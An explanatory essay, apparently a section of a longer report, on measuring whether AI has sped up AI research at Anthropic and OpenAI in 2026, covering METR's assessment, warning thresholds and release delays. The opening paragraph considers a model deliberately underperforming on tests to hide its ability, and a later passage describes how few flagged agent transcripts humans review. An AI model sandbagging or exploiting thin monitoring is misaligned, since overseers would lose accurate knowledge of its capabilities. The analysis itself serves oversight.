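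A model also could not easily hide its ability while driving a fast feedback loop. If it held back in its everyday research as well as on tests, it would not speed that research up. If it held back only on tests, the company's other records would show better results than its test scores implied, such as training runs that needed less computing power than expected.

### Why developers would probably notice something

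Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. Someone has to budget for those chips, and other teams would notice if they were missing, so it would be hard for an AI system to train a much larger successor in secret. Staff also use the company's newest models every day, so they would see their tools improve long before a statistician could confirm that progress had sped up.

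The argument from computing power works better against a secret training run than against a speedup in work done openly. Better algorithms produce a better model from the same chips, so if AI made algorithms improve three times as fast, the company's computing bill could stay the same. Changes to a model's tools and instructions need even less computing power. To notice such a speedup, a company would have to compare its spending with its results. METR recommended that Anthropic do this by tracking the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research.

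Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer notices a change fairly early but takes much longer to understand it. Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025. By April 2026 it had seen the bend in its index, but it was unsure how large the increase was and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. In November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra thought it had already crossed that threshold. Even with Anthropic's internal records, METR found several plausible interpretations for much of the evidence, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

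### Faster work and a self-sustaining loop

Developers could also know that research has become faster without knowing whether the feedback loop could keep accelerating by itself. Below the threshold, a pile like Fermi's multiplies neutrons that come from elsewhere. At a *k* of 0.9, each outside neutron leads to a total of 10, and at 0.99 to a total of 100. The instruments show a large rise in both cases, but the reaction would die out if the outside supply stopped. Similarly, AI could make a company's researchers ten times as fast while progress still depended on new chips and human direction.

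Fermi could test whether his reactor's chain reaction sustained itself by leaving the control rod in place and watching whether the neutron count levelled off. An AI company could run the equivalent test by no longer adding chips and staff and seeing whether progress kept accelerating. No company wants to do this while its rivals keep growing, so it has to estimate how much of its progress came from the extra chips and staff and subtract that, which adds another source of error.

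The cause of a speedup can be unclear even when everyone agrees that it happened. Davidson points out that some recent progress came from better training methods that made AI easier to improve, not from more research effort. Someone who doubts that AI has made researchers much more productive must then believe that a given amount of research improves AI more than expected. Either explanation makes the loop look stronger without showing that it is strong enough to sustain itself.

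A company could instead look for continuing acceleration, but this takes even longer to detect than a change of pace. In the invented index, the pace after the change might rise from 20 points a year to 40 over the first year, averaging 30, instead of jumping to 30 and staying there. With six models, the company would know that progress was faster than before, but its estimate of the acceleration would be only 0.8 standard errors above zero. If the pace kept rising by 20 points a year every year, the estimate would be 3.9 standard errors above zero after two years and 11 models, but by then the company would be progressing at four times its original pace.

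Lewis's objection about unequal steps applies here too, since a curve that bends upwards on one index might be straight on another. A company could avoid this problem by measuring the loop's strength directly. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining loop needs a gain in research productivity only about twice the actual gain over a typical year's progress. A twofold error in measuring this gain would therefore be enough to mistake one for the other. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by a factor of 1.5, even for work they had just finished.

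## The speedup measured at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

### The warning thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have each decided in advance how large a research speedup from AI would count as a warning. Each company compares its current pace with its own past pace, so either could cross its threshold without gaining on the other.

Anthropic's current rule, in effect since July 2026, is the doubling rule that Cotra summarises. Progress must reach, or look set to reach, twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

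This rule can catch a speedup that happens while people still direct the research, a possibility that METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for overlooking in its February risk report. But it doesn't count speedups from extra computing power. Kwa (2026), writing for himself rather than METR, gives an example in which research compute grows eightfold in two years and AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive. Research would then go about five times as fast, but AI would account for only a factor of two, so the company would only just reach its threshold.

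OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. At the "Critical" level, AI can do AI research without people. OpenAI would recognise this either by a superhuman research agent or by improvements as large as a new generation of models taking a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so newer thresholds may differ.

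| Threshold | Speed multiple | Baseline | Time to gain a year on rivals that keep to the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "dramatically accelerated progress" | 2 | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | 1 year |
| OpenAI, "High" | None given | Researchers' work in 2024 | – |
| OpenAI, "Critical", judged by speed | 5, for several months | Pace in 2024 | 3 months |

OpenAI's test of speed would give a late warning. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would equal 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. By the time the company was sure it had met the test, it would have gained a year of progress on any rival that hadn't sped up.

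### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was at the company from 12 August to 29 October and did the work of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

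METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On the chart that dprkay redrew, the new pace is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment settled on about twice the old pace for well-specified tasks. The table converts METR's figures into the time a developer would need to gain a year on rivals that kept to the old pace and copied nothing.

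| METR's estimate | Speed multiple | Time to gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result from other analyses | 1.1 | 10 years |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 2.5 years |
| Lower end of the confidence interval | 1.5 | 2 years |
| Main result | 1.9 | 13 months |
| Upper end of the confidence interval | 2.8 | Under 7 months |
| Highest result from other analyses | 2.9 | Just over 6 months |

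METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate, 80 per cent of that increase would have brought it to about 1.7 times. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup, but it thought causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

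Hiring may have contributed to the speedup. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. Another researcher favoured an explanation that had nothing to do with AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement let the company redact anything that wasn't already public, and let METR disclose that material had been redacted. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. If it was right, publishing the evidence would have shortened the copying delay. But withholding such evidence makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a company has a lead.

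### Why including other developers lowers the estimate

The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The ratio can fall because the recent pace is lower or the earlier pace is higher. For example, if the recent pace is 29 points a year, the ratio is 1.9 with an earlier pace of 15 and 1.4 with an earlier pace of 21.

Bot Mutiny reports two interpretations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speedup and put 1.4 closer to the truth. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other developers do. Other companies' scores could then make earlier progress look faster than it was, and 1.9 would be the better estimate. Tests with private questions could help settle this, because no developer could have tuned its models to them.

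In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic was repeating what OpenAI had done a year earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and they led the field for a while. Anthropic's rate of improvement showed no such change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled, which let Anthropic catch up and take the lead.

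Nobody thought that coding agents had caused OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because the agents weren't yet good enough, so nostalgebraist asks why they should explain Anthropic's. Both companies might have sped up because they had learned to train reasoning models on a large scale, which Anthropic did later. The field's best models aren't improving four times as fast as before 2024, as one might expect if AI had also sped up the research.

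This explanation would fit both the lower estimate of 1.4 and METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. The timing fits less well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before its pace changed, although it may have scaled up that kind of training only later. A one-off change in training methods also wouldn't explain why METR thought AI caused most of the speedup by October 2026. But METR's reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's explanation.

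### How the estimates changed during 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview that the speedup was "well short of" a lasting doubling due to AI. In June, METR (2026) tested the next Mythos model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR couldn't find the upper limit of its abilities. METR still judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, and the small amount of internal evidence Anthropic shared supported this.

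Five months later, with far more access, METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled eight months before that test. Both judgements can be true, since a model can be on trend after the trend has steepened. But a quick test of one model was unlikely to reveal such a change.

Kwa came closer in July, using public information. Anthropic had reported that each contributor was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI hadn't sped up the rest of their work. The usual economic formula then gives a productivity increase of √8, or about 2.8 times, which he estimated would make overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. He then lowered the productivity estimate to about 2.5 times, because AI may write longer code than people do, or code that hardly anyone needs. He guessed that the pace of overall progress might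 double within the next year or so, but METR later estimated that it already had.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered February to July. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says it was less confident in that rating because models had reached the top scores on its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe AI had doubled its speed.

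Anthropic stated publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace, but it was less sure in a private version of the report. Brinsa describes a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, so the public statement implied more precision than Anthropic had.

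METR also reviewed the August report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The public learned this on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. If Anthropic had been progressing at twice its old pace, it would have made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in more than seven months.

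Anthropic's public estimates rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz lists a speedup of at least 1.5 from the company's late September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 from its evaluation of a Haiku model. In a securities filing at the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

A few days later, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Her conclusion depends partly on how strictly one reads the rule. If AI alone has to double the pace, Anthropic falls slightly short, at about 1.7 times by METR's figures. If the total pace has to double and AI only has to be a plausible cause, Anthropic is at the threshold or very close to it.

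The baseline is also debatable. METR's runs until October 2025, when Claude was already writing some of Anthropic's code. If AI had sped up research before then, the increase over a period without AI's help would be larger than 1.9. But the rule uses the fastest sustained rate in that period, and a short fast stretch could give a higher baseline than METR's 19-month average.

Many forecasters had expected a much smaller speedup. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz hadn't expected them to be surprised, because people inside the companies had been warning for some time that they expected very rapid progress.

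### What would happen if the speedup compounded

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple calculation, not hers, shows how this could happen. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If every two years' worth of progress doubles the pace, the next two years' worth would take six months, the two after that three months, and the two after that six weeks. The total time approaches one year, just as the sum of Solomonoff's series approaches four.

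The calculation assumes that each advance doubles the pace again, but METR measured only one change of pace. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, Anthropic will make another two years of progress by October 2027, which is fast but far from an explosion. If the pace kept doubling, two years' worth of progress would have to fit into six weeks by the third step, which is shorter than a typical training run for a new model.

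There is weak evidence that the pace kept rising. dprkay suspects that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. If the pace rose by a third every six months from there, it would be about 3.6 times the old rate by late 2027. A rival still moving at the old rate would then fall more than two and a half years further behind each year, but this pace would still be much slower than Cotra's extrapolation. dprkay warns that the scores are so uncertain that the whole pattern might be noise.

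### How much of the research Claude leads

Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's research in August 2026, according to measures that the company began publishing in September. The share had been below 1 per cent in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish such measures regularly, to show outsiders how quickly AI is building its next generation.

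*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic produced the figure. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 were the most detailed. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated how far AI had automated it.

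The ratings use an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from general instructions while people only supervise. In August, AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

Using Claude to judge Claude's importance is an obvious weakness. If the rating model always overrates Claude's role, the 26 per cent is too high, but that alone wouldn't explain the rise from February unless the overrating also grew. The use of a threshold may be a bigger problem. If many tasks were just short of the level at which Claude "leads", a small improvement could move them all past it at once, so the rise from 1 to 26 per cent might exaggerate how much more useful Claude had become.

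The figures are also a weak basis for predicting when AI will lead most of the work, because the date depends on the curve fitted to them. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches half of the work in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through them reaches half in October 2026. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

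Anthropic published figures on human oversight at the same time. Its monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them, according to IT之家. Because people review so few transcripts, staff would have to rely mostly on automated records to notice a change in how the agents do research.

### OpenAI's training record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025.

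This doesn't mean that OpenAI has a speed multiple of seven. Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in computing power removes about the same percentage of the remaining avoidable loss each year, so the loss falls by less each year. If the avoidable loss had fallen by 2 per cent a year for four years and then began to fall seven times as fast, the next year would bring nearly eight years of progress at the old rate. A different starting point would give a different number.

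OpenAI's public models showed nothing close to a sevenfold speedup. GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, a gain of about 14 points a year, which is close to the field's long-run pace of 13. Better prediction of code may not improve other abilities equally, and much of a finished model's ability comes from later training. OpenAI may also have kept its newest base models for internal use. A much larger model could also have caused some of the fall in loss, in which case the loss would not keep falling as quickly.

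It is unclear how much of the change AI caused. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so it expected the largest effects to come later. But its researchers were already using far more AI. By dprkay's reading of an OpenAI chart, a researcher in the top tenth for AI use was using at least $7,500 worth a day by 15 August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. If that kept doubling every five weeks, it would pass $8 million a day per researcher within a year, so the growth can't continue for long.

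OpenAI's record is a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation, in which each company speeds up once. OpenAI had already sped up in 2024, and its pretraining loss began to fall faster again in 2026. Large-scale training of reasoning models can't directly explain the second change, because that training comes after pretraining. But OpenAI's public models show no matching speedup, so nostalgebraist could still be right about Anthropic.

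### Whether either company stands out

If Anthropic and OpenAI have both sped up, each may be progressing noticeably faster than it used to, but not noticeably faster than the other. We can't tell from the two measurements which company is gaining on the other, because Anthropic's is a score for finished models and OpenAI's is a loss on code.

The two companies could still pull ahead of other developers. A developer that had kept to the old pace since October 2025 would have lost about a year of progress relative to Anthropic by October 2026. No such gap has appeared between public models. The best open-weight models are still only three or four months behind.

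One possible reason is that the followers sped up too, since they can use the same coding agents, learn from the same published research and train on the leading models' outputs. Another possible reason is that Anthropic was catching up with the field for part of the year, so its speedup raised the best public score less. The leading companies may also have kept their largest recent gains for internal use, in which case the public lag is smaller than the real one.

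### The sceptics' case

Anthropic had a commercial reason to appear to be speeding up its research, since investors might pay more for a company whose AI does this. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing for what might be the largest share offering ever when METR published its assessment. Anthropic also chose which data METR could see and which findings METR could publish.

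But Anthropic had reasons to look slow too. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, and crossing a safety threshold would make the company's own pace harder to defend. When Anthropic had to describe a nearly twofold speedup in August, it told the public the figure was below two. So its public statements don't show a consistent attempt to exaggerate.

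METR depends on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its assessments, though the companies give it free access to their models. It needs their cooperation for future work, which could make it more cautious about offending them. But here METR criticised Anthropic's wording and disclosed how much the company had redacted.

A more serious weakness is that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it is unclear how well the result applies to more complicated work. When METR gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. EconoTimes reports that AI had not yet independently carried out any major, high-impact model-training task at Anthropic. A company could therefore double its pace on AECI while speeding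 up much less on open-ended work.

Anthropic may also have tuned its models more closely to the tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that the company optimises more for its internal tests than for independent ones. If this tendency grew after October 2025, its scores would have risen faster than its models improved. METR acknowledged that a problem like this could have raised its estimate. The problem would have less effect on Anthropic's records of how much computing power each training run needed, but outsiders can't check those records.

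### Stronger models that stay inside the companies

Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and went at the same pace before and after. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. People outside Anthropic saw these scores only because METR was able to publish them.

The scores don't show a very large gap between internal and public models. dprkay notes that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the new pace. But on 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. METR's access had ended four weeks earlier, so its chart may not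 include the models that worried the employees.

A growing delay between internal use and release could hide a speedup completely. If a company makes two years of progress in a year, but its release delay grows from one month to seven over the same period, the public sees only six months of internal work. At twice the old pace, that is one year of progress, exactly what outsiders would have expected without a speedup. In general, the public sees a pace of

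*m* × (1 − *d*),

where *m* is the true speed multiple and *d* is the number of years by which the delay grows each year. If the company later shortened the delay again, the public would see a sudden jump, even if nothing unusual had happened in its research that month.

Regular tests of public models, such as METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues, can show that those models are improving rapidly, but they also can't show how quickly a company's best internal model is improving. Companies can also run the same model with far more computing power than their customers can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference at roughly 10,000-fold. Even a public model may therefore do much more for its developer's research than outside tests suggest.

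Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of research that Claude leads. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic instead, which wouldn't depend on the company's consent. With either approach, outsiders could learn how fast Anthropic is improving compared with its own past, but they would need the same information from its rivals to tell whether it is pulling ahead.
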